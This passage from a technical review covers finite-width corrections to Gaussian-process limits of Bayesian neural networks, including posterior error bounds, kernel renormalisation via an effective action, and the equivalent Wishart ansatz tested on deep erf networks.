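| Basteri and Trevisan | W_2 | N^(-1/2) | any | through the smallest eigenvalue | yes |
| Celli and Peccati | W_2 and total variation | N^(-1) | any | unknown | yes |
| Celli | convex | N^(-1/2) | any | faster than exponential | yes |
| Wiederhold and colleagues | W_2, largest gap in a region | N^(-1/2) | one | none | no |
| Eldan and colleagues | W_2, average over a sphere | slower than any power | one | none | tanh worked out |

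*Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) extends the finite-input approach to a general class of architectures. Wiederhold and colleagues note that it recovers the N^(-1/2) rate but does not make explicit how the constant depends on the inputs.

### From prior error to posterior error

A bound on the total variation distance between the network's prior and the Gaussian process prior implies a bound on the distance between their posteriors. Let δ be the distance between the two joint priors for the outputs at all training and test inputs. As before, ℓ is the likelihood, and Z_N and Z are its averages under the network's prior and under the Gaussian process.

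1. The posterior probability of an event A is the prior average of ℓ restricted to A, divided by Z_N for the network or Z for the Gaussian process.
2. The restricted likelihood lies between 0 and sup ℓ, so its averages under the two priors differ by at most δ sup ℓ. The same holds for Z_N and Z.
3. Replacing the network's numerator by the Gaussian process's therefore changes the posterior probability by at most δ sup(ℓ)/Z, and replacing the denominator changes it by at most the same amount.

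The total variation distance between the posteriors is thus at most 2 sup(ℓ)/Z times δ. Treating both replacements together removes the factor of 2. Celli and Peccati derive their posterior bound of order 1/N from their bound on the prior.

We can see how quickly the factor 1/Z grows by considering P perpendicular inputs of length 1 and an erf network with σ_u² = σ_a² = 1/2, σ_v = 1 and no output bias. Every pair of inputs is then like the pair in the earlier example. We set T = 0.1, scale the likelihood to a maximum of 1, and assume that the targets have typical size under the model, meaning that y·(K + T·I)^(-1) y = P.

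| P | Z | 2/Z | Width needed for a bound of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 7.8 | at least 15 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁵ | at least 800,000 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | at least 2 × 10⁵⁰ |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁸⁹ | about 10⁴⁹⁰ | at least 10⁴⁹⁰ |

These widths are minimum values because they use the prior error at a single input, about 0.1/N, and the joint error is at least as large. The requirement is weaker for smooth functions of one variable, because neighbouring examples are partly redundant. In the rejection-sampling experiment of Hron, Bahri and colleagues, the widest networks were accepted with probability 0.0043, so 2/Z was about 465. A prior error of 10⁻⁴ would still have given a useful guarantee there, but no realistic width would give one with a thousand informative examples.

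The approximation can be accurate even when the bound is vacuous, because the bound covers the worst case, in which the whole discrepancy between the priors lies where the likelihood is large. If the ratio of the two prior densities stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε wherever the likelihood is appreciable, the posteriors differ by at most about ε, however small Z is. Estimating this ratio requires an expansion in powers of 1/N.

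### The first correction to the kernel and the predictions

Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues, in *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks*, give a general formula for the first correction to the hidden-layer kernel. In the mixture of Gaussians that describes a finite network, the data favour some kernels K_N over others, and for small changes in K_N the log-probability of the targets is approximately linear in the kernel. With Γ = K + T·I, the posterior average of the kernel for one hidden layer and one output is

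⟨K_N(x, x′)⟩ ≈ K(x, x′) + (1/2) Σ B_μν Cov(K_N(x, x′), K_N(x_μ, x_ν)),

where B = Γ^(-1) y yᵀ Γ^(-1) − Γ^(-1), the sum runs over all pairs of training inputs, and the covariance is that of the prior. The covariance is of order 1/N. If the targets really came from the Gaussian process, y yᵀ would equal Γ on average and B would average to zero. The kernel therefore shifts in response to targets whose pattern the prior did not anticipate.

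The noise level T also affects the correction. When T is very large, the labels enter only at second order in 1/T. When T is close to zero and K is invertible, B is approximately K^(-1)(y yᵀ − K)K^(-1), so the shift depends on the difference between y yᵀ and K. With several outputs of the same kind, the shifts add up, so the number of outputs must also be small compared with N.

For erf, the covariance involves an average of four activations, which has no closed form for general inputs. Simulation is an easy alternative, because it requires only draws of single hidden units from the prior. To first order, the posterior multiplies the prior density of each unit by

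1 + (σ_v²/2N)(q − E[q]), with q = φᵀBφ,

where φ is again the vector of the unit's activations at the training inputs. Units whose activations line up with Γ^(-1)y become slightly more probable. The standard deviation of σ_v²q/(2N) across prior draws also provides a test, since the expansion is unreliable unless this number is well below 1.

Predictions change for two reasons: the average kernel moves, and K_N still fluctuates around its average. Yaida's first-order formula for the predictive mean contains terms linear in the targets and terms cubic in them. For one target y at x, both effects combine into

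y (y²/Γ − 3)/(2Γ²) × [ Cov(K_N(x, x′), K_N(x, x)) − (K(x, x′)/Γ) Var(K_N(x, x)) ].

In the two-input erf example with y = 1 and T = 0.1, the mean at x′ = (0, 1) changes from 0.383 to 0.383 − 0.041/N, which is negligible even for ten units. The correction changes sign at y² = 3Γ, or |y| = 1.30. The finite network has heavier tails than the Gaussian process, so under its posterior a moderate target is slightly more likely to be noise and an extreme one slightly more likely to be real. The correction also grows with the cube of the target, reaching +1.28/N at y = 3, about four standard deviations from zero.

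Lu works through a similar example with cosine units, where the correction to the mean happens to cancel if the observation is noise-free, but not if it is noisy. In the erf example, the correction is −0.022/N even without noise. Lu also calculates how the predictive variance at finite width depends on the observed target. In the erf example, the variance at the training input is 0.082 + 0.008/N for y = 1.

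Experiments support the first-order theory, mostly for simple networks. Halverson and colleagues fitted the non-Gaussian part of the prior to the fourth moments of networks with one hidden layer, and found that a single coefficient was enough to predict the sixth moments too. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues sampled the posterior of linear networks with two hidden layers on 5,000 handwritten digits. As the theory predicts, the kernels' deviation from their infinite-width values was proportional to 1/N and twice as large in the second layer as in the first. ReLU networks with three hidden layers and 1,000 digits also showed the 1/N decay. The general formula is still a conjecture, since its derivation does not bound the omitted terms.

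A finite-width network can predict better than its infinite-width limit. Yaida computed predictions with finite-width corrections for a network with activation z² on handwritten digits. With few training examples, test accuracy was highest at a finite width, although Yaida calls for larger experiments.

### When the expansion stops being small

Depth is one reason the expansion can fail. For linear networks at the critical weight variance, Yaida's recursion gives an excess kurtosis of 6(1/N_1 + … + 1/N_L) at a single input, and for ReLU the 6 becomes 15. Each layer adds fluctuations to those from earlier layers, so the correction is small only when depth divided by width is small. The prior covariance of a deep nonlinear network also has a correction of order 1/N, which is absent with one hidden layer.

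In erf networks, considering only a single input again underestimates the effect of finite width. Each layer multiplies an inherited fluctuation in the variance by the slope of the variance map, which is 0.79 at the fixed point for σ_w² = 1 without biases. Inherited fluctuations therefore shrink with depth, and Yaida's recursion gives an excess kurtosis that rises from 4.0/N for one hidden layer to only 10.7/N for very many. Fluctuations in the correlation between inputs barely shrink, because the slope of the correlation map is close to 1. For two uncorrelated inputs, the variance of the random correlation grows from 1/N after one hidden layer to about 9/N after ten, almost as fast as in a linear network.

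The number of examples matters even with one hidden layer. Return to the sign network with P perpendicular inputs, and let the targets be ±1 with negligible noise. The first-order formula gives

⟨K_N(x_μ, x_ν)⟩ ≈ y_μ y_ν/N for μ ≠ ν,

where the infinite-width kernel is zero. With 1,000 units, each entry changes by only 0.001, which nobody would notice in a plot of the kernel matrix. But the changes all follow the pattern of the labels. Together they multiply the kernel's eigenvalue in the direction of y by 1 + (P − 1)/N. The increase is 1% for 10 examples, 10% for 100 and 100% for 1,000. By then the first correction is as large as the quantity it corrects, and the terms of higher order are no longer negligible.

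## Correcting the kernel when the training set is as large as the width

Expansions in powers of 1/N assume that the training set size P is much smaller than the width N. When the two are comparable, it is better to let both go to infinity at a fixed load α = P/N, which is called the proportional regime. For one hidden layer and one output, the Gaussian process formulas for the mean and variance stay the same, except that a single number q multiplies the NNGP kernel K, where q depends on the load, the noise and the labels.

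The networks in this section have no output bias, so K is proportional to the readout variance σ_v².

### Why the ratio of examples to units matters

The functions that a finite network draws from its prior vary in overall size, partly because the readout weights are larger in some draws than in others. A natural measure of this is

q = (v_1² + … + v_N²)/(Nσ_v²).

Under the prior, q has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/N), which is 0.045 for 1,000 units. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) gives the log probability density of q as −(N/2)(q − 1 − log q), to leading order in N. With 1,000 units, q = 2 is therefore about e^153 times less probable than q = 1.

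The labels can outweigh even this factor. Suppose their mean square is four times what the kernel K predicts. A process with kernel 2K then makes each label about e^0.65 times more probable, on average, than one with kernel K. A hundred examples contribute a factor of e^65, which is far too small to make q = 2 likely, but a thousand contribute e^653, which is more than enough. Doubling both N and P doubles all these exponents, so the most probable value of q depends on N and P only through the ratio P/N.

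### Deriving the effective action

Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022) derived a formula for this competition in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*. Their derivation has six main steps, given here in this section's notation.

1. Describe the prior over the P training outputs by its characteristic function, the average of exp(−i Σ t_μ f(x_μ)). It has one Fourier variable t_μ for each example.
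2. Average over the readout weights. They are Gaussian and independent, so the result is a product of N identical factors, one per hidden unit. Each factor is the average of exp(−σ_v²A²/2N) over the unit's input weights, where A = Σ t_μ φ(u·x_μ) is a weighted sum of its activations at the training inputs.
3. Treat A as a Gaussian variable with the correct variance, t·Kt/σ_v². Each factor then equals (1 + t·Kt/N)^(-1/2), and the characteristic function is (1 + t·Kt/N)^(-N/2).
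4. Rewrite this function as the average of exp(−q t·Kt/2), where Nq has a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. For each value of q, the exponential is the characteristic function of a Gaussian process with kernel qK. The network's prior is therefore a mixture of such processes.
5. Multiply the prior density of q by the probability of the labels under kernel qK. Up to constants, the posterior density of q is exp(−N S(q)/2), with

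S(q) = q − log q + (α/P) log det(T·I + qK) + (α/P) y·(T·I + qK)^(-1) y.

6. Let N go to infinity. The density concentrates at the minimum of S, so predictions use the kernel qK with q at this minimum.

Physicists call S the effective action. Pacelli and colleagues write it with two variables, and eliminating one of them gives the form above. The first two terms come from the prior and the last two from the data. As α goes to zero, only q − log q remains, and its minimum at q = 1 recovers the NNGP.

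### The unproved step

Step 3 uses a Gaussian equivalence, which replaces the activations of a hidden unit with Gaussian variables that have the same covariance. For a linear network the replacement is exact, because the activations are already Gaussian. For erf, Pacelli and colleagues justify it with extensions of the Breuer–Major theorem, a central limit theorem for sums of nonlinear functions of correlated Gaussian variables. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the resulting action is exact in the proportional regime.

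The theorem requires the pre-activations at different training inputs to be weakly correlated. With random inputs of dimension d and an activation such as erf, its conditions hold only if the number of training examples, P, is at most of order √d. For a 784-pixel image, √d is 28, but the experiments use a thousand examples or more. Pacelli and colleagues consider this limit too pessimistic, because for linear and some quadratic activations they can derive the same action without the theorem, even when P is proportional to d. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues still describe the justification as informal.

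The approximation also fails for some choices of the Fourier variables. If only one t_μ is non-zero, A is a multiple of a single activation, which is not Gaussian. Pacelli and colleagues assume that such cases contribute negligibly. For individual outputs, this assumption leads to the wrong excess kurtosis. The mixture in step 4 gives every output 6/N, the value for a linear network, but the true value for erf at V = 1 is 1.7/N.

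The mixture is much more accurate for quantities that involve all the outputs together. For the sign network with P perpendicular inputs in the previous section, the exact variance of the sum of squared outputs is 2P(1 + (P − 1)/N). The mixture gives 2P(1 + (P + 2)/N), which is almost the same when P is large. This test is more relevant because the posterior depends on all P outputs at once.

Baglioni, Keup and colleagues tested the mixture on actual networks. They estimated how fast the probability of unusual kernel sizes falls in the prior, at α = 1 and with up to 500 examples. They used special sampling methods to reach the far tails. The results followed the predicted lopsided curve, which is steeper below q = 1 than above it, rather than the symmetric curve of a Gaussian approximation. For erf, the remaining discrepancies were small but grew with depth.

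Two kinds of problem call for more caution, and one is a network with large hidden biases. A unit with a large bias is nearly saturated at every input, so it responds weakly to all of them, and the theory does not account for this shared variation. In the earlier erf network with perpendicular inputs, σ_u² = σ_a² = 1/2, and labels split evenly between +1 and −1, the true change in q at small loads is about 17% larger than the theory predicts.

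The other is data with very few input dimensions. With one input and a hidden bias, all of a unit's activations depend on only two random numbers, u and a, so their weighted sum need not be Gaussian, however many examples there are. The first-order formulas of the previous section do not assume that this sum is Gaussian, so they are safer for such data as long as the corrections are small.

### The rescaling factor without noise

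When T goes to zero and K is invertible, the action simplifies to

S(q) = q − log q + α log q + αs/q, with s = y·K^(-1)y/P.

The number s measures how the labels compare with the prior. If the labels were drawn from the Gaussian process, s would be close to 1. Larger values mean the labels are bigger or more irregular than is typical under the prior, and smaller values mean they are smaller or more regular.

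Setting the derivative of S to zero gives q² − (1 − α)q − αs = 0, whose positive solution is

q = [ (1 − α) + √((1 − α)² + 4αs) ] / 2.

| s | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 3.26 |

When s = 1, the square root equals 1 + α and q = 1, so there is no correction at any load. When α is small, q is approximately 1 + α(s − 1). When α is large, q approaches s, the scale determined by the data alone.

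The row with s = 4 corresponds to an erf network with σ_v = 1 and no biases, given perpendicular inputs whose pre-activations have variance 0.31. The kernel matrix is then 0.25 times the identity, so the outputs have a prior mean square of 0.25. Labels of ±1 have a mean square of 1, which gives s = 4. The Gaussian equivalence is easy to justify here because, once the readout weights are fixed, the outputs at different inputs are independent and each is a sum of many small contributions with total variance 0.25q. At α = 1, conditioning on the data doubles the mean square of the readout weights. If the data set instead stays fixed as the network widens, the posterior of any single weight converges to its prior.

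At zero temperature, q has no effect on the predictive mean, because multiplying K and k by the same number leaves k·K^(-1)y unchanged. Where the single-factor theory holds, someone who needs only the posterior mean of a noise-free regression can therefore use the ordinary NNGP formula, even when P equals N. The predictive variance, however, becomes q times the NNGP variance, so q = 2 widens the predictive intervals by 41% and q = 0.5 narrows them by 29%.

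The mean does not change, even though the data can change the hidden layer considerably. In the sign network of the previous section, s = 1 and so q = 1, yet with 1,000 examples and 1,000 units, the eigenvalue of the hidden-layer kernel K_N in the direction of the labels doubles according to the first-order formula. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues distinguish this hidden-layer kernel from the effective kernel qK, which determines the predictions. Under the Gaussian equivalence, a unit's activation at a new input is a fixed linear combination of its activations at the training inputs, with coefficients k·K^(-1), plus an independent remainder. The labels change the activations at the training inputs but not these coefficients, so the network's output at the new input is the same combination of its outputs at the training inputs, plus noise whose variance is proportional to q.

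The rescaling factor is also closely related to the marginal likelihood, which the earlier procedure used to tune the prior variances. The last two terms of S are, up to a constant, −2/N times the log marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process with kernel qK. If the modeller has already chosen σ_v² to maximise the marginal likelihood, the sum of these two terms has its minimum at q = 1, as does q − log q, so the correction vanishes at every load and noise level. A large |q − 1| is therefore a sign that the prior has the wrong overall scale.

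Matthews and colleagues tuned the variances in this way and still found a poor match on the yacht data. Because a common weight variance acts mainly as an overall scale in their ReLU networks, a single rescaling factor is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

### Predictions with noise

When T is positive, the minimum of S has no closed form, but finding it is easy. Let λ_j be the eigenvalues of K and c_j the component of y along the j-th eigenvector. The condition for the minimum is

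1 − 1/q + (1/N) Σ λ_j/(T + qλ_j) − (1/N) Σ c_j² λ_j/(T + qλ_j)² = 0.

After one eigenvalue decomposition, which takes time of order P³, this is an equation in a single unknown.

With noise, q changes the mean as well as the variance. The regression now reproduces a fraction qλ_j/(qλ_j + T) of the labels' component along eigenvector j, so a larger q makes the network follow the labels more closely. In the example with K = 0.25·I, labels of ±1 and α = 1, noise of variance 0.1 lowers q from 2 to 1.72. The average output at a training input is then 81% of the label, compared with 71% for the NNGP.

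Noise also reduces the effective number of training examples, because directions in which λ_j is much smaller than T contribute almost nothing to either sum. The effective load is roughly Σ λ_j/(λ_j + T) divided by N, which can be far below P/N. This may explain the good matches that Matthews and colleagues found on two data sets with P/N = 2. The zero-temperature value of s can be misleading for the same reason. When the labels are slightly noisy, dividing by tiny eigenvalues can make s very large, so it should be computed from the full equation instead.

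### Experiments with erf networks

Pacelli and colleagues first tested the theory on erf networks with one hidden layer. The networks learned to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, and cars and planes in CIFAR-10, by regression with the two classes labeled 0 and 1. The temperature was 0.001, low enough to approximate the noise-free case. The predicted test loss followed the measured loss as the width and the number of examples varied.

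Baglioni, Pacelli and colleagues ran a more careful study in *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (2024). They trained erf networks without biases on one regression task from MNIST and one from CIFAR-10, and sampled the posterior with Langevin dynamics at several temperatures, including 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. A typical run produced 50 million weight configurations. They discarded the start of each run and reduced the step size until the results stopped changing. Reducing the step size mattered most at high temperature, where too large a step could push the measured loss past even the infinite-width value.

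The measured loss is the average squared error of individual networks drawn from the posterior. For a test example with label y_0, it equals the squared difference between y_0 and the predictive mean, plus the predictive variance. In the noise-free theory only the variance depends on width, so finite networks should have a lower loss than the NNGP predicts when s < 1 and a higher one when s > 1.

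One set of runs varied the width while holding the load α at 1/4. The infinite-width theory has no equivalent of these runs, because its load is always zero. The loss predicted by the effective action matched the measured loss on both data sets and at all temperatures.

In another set of experiments, P stayed at 1,000 while the width varied. As the networks widened, their loss approached the NNGP prediction from below on MNIST and from above on CIFAR-10. The theory predicted both directions, and they held at every temperature tested. The narrowest networks deviated slightly but measurably from the theory, as expected, since it assumes large N and P.

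The two data sets also responded differently to noise. Lower temperatures always reduced the loss on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, whether T = 0.03 or T = 0.1 gave the lower loss depended on the width. The theory reproduced this dependence as well.

The direction of the width effect depends on the readout variance σ_v² as well as the data set. Since K is proportional to σ_v², s is proportional to 1/σ_v², so reducing σ_v² can move a task from s < 1 to s > 1. Baglioni, Pacelli and colleagues varied σ_v² at T = 0.1 for three widths. Reducing it lowered the test loss at every width and gradually removed the differences between widths. This is because, in the noise-free theory, the mean does not depend on σ_v, while the predictive variance shrinks towards zero as σ_v decreases, in proportion to σ_v when s is large.

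Unlike q, the variance of the input weights changes the shape of the kernel. For P = N = 1,000, the theory predicts that classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 is highest at an intermediate input-weight variance. On MNIST, smaller variances were better in both layers over the range examined.

These experiments support using a rescaled kernel to describe finite networks, but they do not show that finite width is an advantage. The MNIST networks had a lower average loss partly because their outputs varied less across posterior samples, and a suitable readout variance can achieve a similar reduction at infinite width. In *Kernel shape renormalization explains output-output correlations in finite Bayesian one-hidden-layer networks*, Baglioni, Giambagli and colleagues (2024) compared tuned Gaussian processes with ReLU networks trained with the Adam optimiser. Performance was similar on two image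 data sets, though the Adam-trained networks did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 at a load of about 15.

### Several outputs need a matrix

A network with D outputs has D readout vectors, v_1 to v_D, which share the same hidden units. At infinite width, with independent Gaussian noise, the network is equivalent to D separate networks. At finite load, the labels can make the readout vectors correlated. A single factor multiplying the kernel cannot represent these correlations, so a symmetric D × D matrix Q replaces it. The covariance between output a at x and output b at x′ becomes Q_ab K(x, x′). Q has D(D + 1)/2 independent entries, which is 55 for ten classes.

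Without noise, the matrix is no harder to compute than q. Define the D × D matrix M = YᵀK^(-1)Y/P, where Y is the P × D matrix of labels. Minimising the action gives

Q² − (1 − α)Q − αM = 0.

Q has the same eigenvectors as M, and each eigenvalue of Q follows from the scalar formula with s replaced by the corresponding eigenvalue of M. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, had already found this pattern in linear networks, where kernel renormalisation originated.

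Baglioni, Giambagli and colleagues showed that the posterior average of v_a·v_b/N, the overlap between the readout vectors for classes a and b, equals σ_v² Q_ab. They checked this on CIFAR-10 with ten classes, 1,000 examples and T = 0.01. At α = 0.1, the off-diagonal entries were very small. At α = 1, the readout vectors for cars, ships and trucks had overlaps of about −0.1, and the predicted and measured values agreed. A plausible reason for the negative overlaps is that vehicles activate similar hidden units, so telling the classes apart requires readout weights of opposite signs on those units. The test loss also agreed with the theory on MNIST with two and three classes and on CIFAR-10 with two, four and ten, apart from deviations at small widths.

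Other architectures can need more complex corrections even with one output. In convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image, a separate factor multiplies each local component of the kernel, as *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (2024) explains.

### When hidden units specialise

A matrix Q still leaves K's dependence on the inputs unchanged. This approximation can fail badly when P is far larger than N and approaches the number of weights, about dN for a network with d inputs. Individual hidden units may then learn distinct features of the task, which is called specialisation.

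Most of the theory concerns a student network that learns from labels generated by a teacher network with the same architecture and random weights. Winther (2000), in *Computing with Finite and Infinite Networks*, compared a Bayesian student with a Gaussian process that used the arcsine kernel. The teacher had N sigmoidal hidden units, and the inputs were random vectors of high dimension d. He found that a Gaussian process generally needs about d^k examples to learn features of order k, meaning products of k input components. A teacher that computes an odd function has no quadratic features, so after learning the linear part from about d examples, the Gaussian process improves little until it has about d³.

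The Bayesian network followed the same learning curve at first. For the noise and weight variances studied, the theory predicts an abrupt transition at P = 2.51dN, where each student unit aligns with a different teacher unit and the error drops well below that of the Gaussian process. With 30 inputs and 5 hidden units, the transition comes at about 380 examples, a load of 75, whereas d³ is 27,000. Rescaling the arcsine kernel cannot reproduce this improvement, because the network has learned cubic and higher features that the kernel would need many more examples to capture.

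Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, extended the analysis to general activations, with P proportional to d² and N proportional to d. They expand the activation in Hermite polynomials and find that the terms behave differently:

- The student learns the linear term completely, because d² examples are far more than its d unknowns require.
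- It can learn the quadratic term gradually, without identifying any individual teacher unit.
- Higher terms act like noise until the student's hidden units align with the teacher's.

Odd activations such as erf and tanh have no quadratic term. In simulations with an odd activation, the error stayed constant as the training set grew and then fell suddenly at the transition, so a flat learning curve for such a network does not show that more data won't help.

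The transition can require a lot of data. For ReLU units with Gaussian input weights, N = d/2 and noise variance 0.1, Barbier and colleagues place it at P ≈ 5.54d². With 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, that is about 125,000 examples, or about 11 per input weight. Their formulas rely on the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics, but agree closely with simulations.

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, tested networks with 150 inputs, 75 hidden units and the activation tanh(2x). Once it had enough data, an optimally trained network outperformed both the best kernel method and a model with 33,750 hidden units whose input weights were fixed at random values. They also report that in the proportional regime, where P is only of order N, a student's input weights have no overlap with the teacher's and the network reduces to a linear model.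 Others had first conjectured this result and later proved it for teacher–student problems. The rescaled kernel therefore applies in a different range of P from the one where specialisation occurs.

A sampler may miss the transition. Winther's algorithm often got stuck in the unspecialised solution even where the theory favoured the specialised one, and he expected the same of Monte Carlo methods. In the ReLU example, Barbier and colleagues' Monte Carlo runs reached the specialised solution only if they started near the teacher's weights. In other cases the search succeeded, but the time it took appeared to grow exponentially with d. These results are for teachers with discrete readout weights, and the evidence for Gaussian readouts is less conclusive. Samples that agree with a rescaled NNGP at very large P may therefore come from a long-lived state where the exact posterior no longer concentrates.

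The transition is hard to locate for real data. The erf experiments used at most a few thousand images of 784 or 1,024 pixels, so P was far below dN in all but the narrowest networks. But the pixels of natural images are strongly correlated, so the effective dimension may be much smaller than the number of pixels. Winther estimated an effective dimension of order 10 for handwritten digits with about 400 pixels, based on the success of fourth-order kernels. For a network with 50 hidden units, by his formula, the transition occurs at about 50,000 examples if d is 400, but at only about 1,300 if d is 10.

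## Correcting deep erf networks

A single number q corrects the kernel of a network with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, every hidden layer has its own random kernel, and each depends on the one below. For linear networks, an exact formula gives the combined effect of the fluctuations in these kernels. The same formula is approximate for erf networks, but it has worked well in experiments with up to about ten hidden layers.

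### Linear networks: an exact mixture

Consider a network with hidden layers of widths N_1, …, N_L, one output and no biases. The random kernel of layer ℓ at the training inputs is

R_ℓ(x_μ, x_ν) = (σ_w²/N_ℓ) Σ φ(z_i^(ℓ)(x_μ)) φ(z_i^(ℓ)(x_ν)),

where i runs over the layer's units, and R_0 is the fixed kernel K_1 of the first pre-activations. If φ is the identity, the fluctuations simplify as follows.

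1. Hold R_(ℓ−1) fixed. The pre-activations of each unit in layer ℓ, taken at all P training inputs, form a Gaussian vector with covariance R_(ℓ−1), and the vectors of different units are independent.
2. R_ℓ is therefore σ_w² times a sample covariance matrix of N_ℓ Gaussian vectors. Such a matrix has a Wishart distribution with N_ℓ degrees of freedom.
3. For any fixed vector t, the number t·R_ℓt equals its mean times a random factor q_ℓ, where N_ℓq_ℓ has a chi-squared distribution with N_ℓ degrees of freedom. This distribution is the same for every t and every R_(ℓ−1).
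4. Given R_L, the outputs are Gaussian with characteristic function exp(−t·R_Lt/2). Applying step 3 once per layer, from the top down, turns its average into the average of exp(−q_1⋯q_L t·Kt/2), where K is the NNGP kernel.

The outputs of a deep linear network thus have the same distribution as a draw from the NNGP multiplied by √(q_1⋯q_L). *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks* (Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues, 2024) proved this for any number of examples and any width. With D outputs, each q_ℓ becomes a D × D Wishart matrix if every hidden layer has more than D units. Hanin and Zlokapa had already found an exact expression in terms of Meijer G-functions, a broad family of special functions, but the connection with a rescaled kernel is hard to see in that form.

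With Gaussian noise, the posterior of a linear network is also a mixture, now over the product Q = q_1⋯q_L. As with one hidden layer, conditioning on the labels reweights each value of Q by the probability of the labels under the kernel QK. The exact prediction is therefore an average over the single scalar Q, however many weights the network has.

Depth makes large values of Q much more likely. If all layers have width N, the most probable way to reach a given Q is for each layer to contribute a factor Q^(1/L), and the log probability is about

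−(NL/2)(Q^(1/L) − 1 − log Q^(1/L)).

With 1,000 units per layer, Q = 2 is e^153 times less probable than Q = 1 in a network with one hidden layer, but only e^12 times less probable in a network with ten. The same labels can therefore rescale a deep network's kernel much more easily than a shallow one's.

### The equivalent Wishart ansatz

In an erf network, the pre-activations are still Gaussian given the kernel of the layer below, but the activations are not, so R_ℓ no longer has a Wishart distribution. In 2026, Baglioni and colleagues proposed an approximation called the equivalent Wishart ansatz. They pass R_ℓ through the infinite-width recursion for the remaining layers to get the output kernel that would result if those layers were infinitely wide. They then treat this kernel as Wishart, with N_ℓ degrees of freedom and a mean obtained from R_(ℓ−1) in the same way. This neglects corrections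 of order 1/N to the mean.

Steps 3 and 4 then apply as before. The output prior becomes a mixture of Gaussian processes with kernel QK, where K is now the deep erf kernel K_(L+1). For equal widths, the effective action is

S = Σ (q_ℓ − log q_ℓ) + (α/P) log det(T·I + QK) + (α/P) y·(T·I + QK)^(-1) y.

The last two terms depend only on the product Q, so at the minimum all the q_ℓ are equal and Q = q^L. However deep the network is, only one unknown remains, and finding it takes one eigenvalue decomposition of K. Without noise, q satisfies

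q^L (q − 1 + α) = αs,

where s = y·K^(-1)y/P, as in the formula for one hidden layer.

The correction can reverse the effect of depth on the predictive variance. Take an erf network with σ_w² = 1, no biases, and perpendicular inputs whose first pre-activations have variance 1. Let the labels be ±1 without noise, and let P = N. At a new input perpendicular to all the others, the ansatz gives:

| Hidden layers | s | Q | NNGP variance | Corrected variance |
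|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 1.47 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 3.92 | 2.79 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 6.42 | 5.42 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Under the NNGP, the variance falls by two thirds between one and ten hidden layers, but with the correction it rises. Each erf layer shrinks the outputs under the prior, so labels of ±1 become increasingly large relative to those outputs. The extra layers also make a large Q easier to reach.

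The ansatz is poor for a single output. For ten hidden layers it gives an excess kurtosis of 60/N, the same as for a linear network, whereas Yaida's recursion for erf at σ_w² = 1 gives a limit of 10.7/N. But the correlations between inputs fluctuate almost as much as in a linear network, and they matter far more to the posterior because a training set of 500 examples has almost 125,000 pairs of inputs. Erf still damps these fluctuations slightly. This may explain why large values of Q were slightly less likely than the ansatz predicts when Baglioni and colleagues simulated the prior of erf networks with three and five hidden layers.

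Some directions in the space of outputs also violate the ansatz. Baglioni and colleagues give the example of inputs that all have the same positive correlation with one another. The sum of a hidden erf unit's activations over all inputs then depends mainly on one shared random number, and it is bounded because erf is, whereas a Wishart matrix has no such bound. They argue that this one direction adds only a term of order log P to the log probability of the labels, while the other P − 1 directions add a term of order P. To check this, they constructed 500 inputs with pairwise correlation 0.5 and set every label to 1. The predicted and sampled losses agreed well across the widths and depths they tested.

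### Tests on erf networks

The main tests used erf networks with 200 units in every hidden layer, noise variance T = 0.1, no biases and prior precision 1, which means σ_w² = 1. At that weight variance, correlations between inputs survive for dozens of layers, so the deep kernels still carry information about the data. Baglioni and colleagues varied the depth from one hidden layer to about ten and the training set up to 500 examples, a load of 2.5. There were three regression tasks with a single output:

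- digits 0 and 1 from MNIST
- cars and planes from CIFAR-10
- Gaussian inputs with labels from a linear function.

They sampled the posterior with Langevin dynamics and, independently, with the No-U-Turn sampler, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that sets trajectory lengths automatically. A typical data point came from about ten million sampled networks.

The NNGP became less accurate with depth on every task. At small loads it was adequate for shallow networks, but at larger loads it was inaccurate even for those. On CIFAR-10 it often gave the wrong trend with depth as well as the wrong values. The ansatz followed the measured losses much more closely.

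To measure the improvement, Baglioni and colleagues define

R² = 1 − (sum of squared relative errors of the ansatz) / (sum of squared relative errors of the NNGP).

An R² of 1 means the ansatz explains the whole finite-width effect, and 0 means it is no better than the NNGP. For erf networks, R² averaged 0.990 for the training loss and 0.953 for the test error over the three tasks. The test-error values were 0.999 on MNIST and 0.955 on CIFAR-10, which implies about 0.905 for the Gaussian inputs, the lowest value in the study.

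R² compares squared errors, so it makes the remaining error look smaller than it is. At R² = 0.99, the typical error is 10% of the NNGP's. At 0.95 it is 22%, and at 0.905 it is 31%. If the NNGP were wrong by 50%, the error at R² = 0.95 would still be about 11%.

The largest deviations for erf occurred on the Gaussian inputs at a load of 2.5. The ansatz was very accurate for one hidden layer and less accurate for deeper networks, but its error in the test loss never exceeded 5–8%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it remained predictive at the same load, even with more than three hidden layers. Baglioni and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the growing error, including errors in the distribution of Q that build up over layers and changes in the kernel's shape that a single factor cannot represent.

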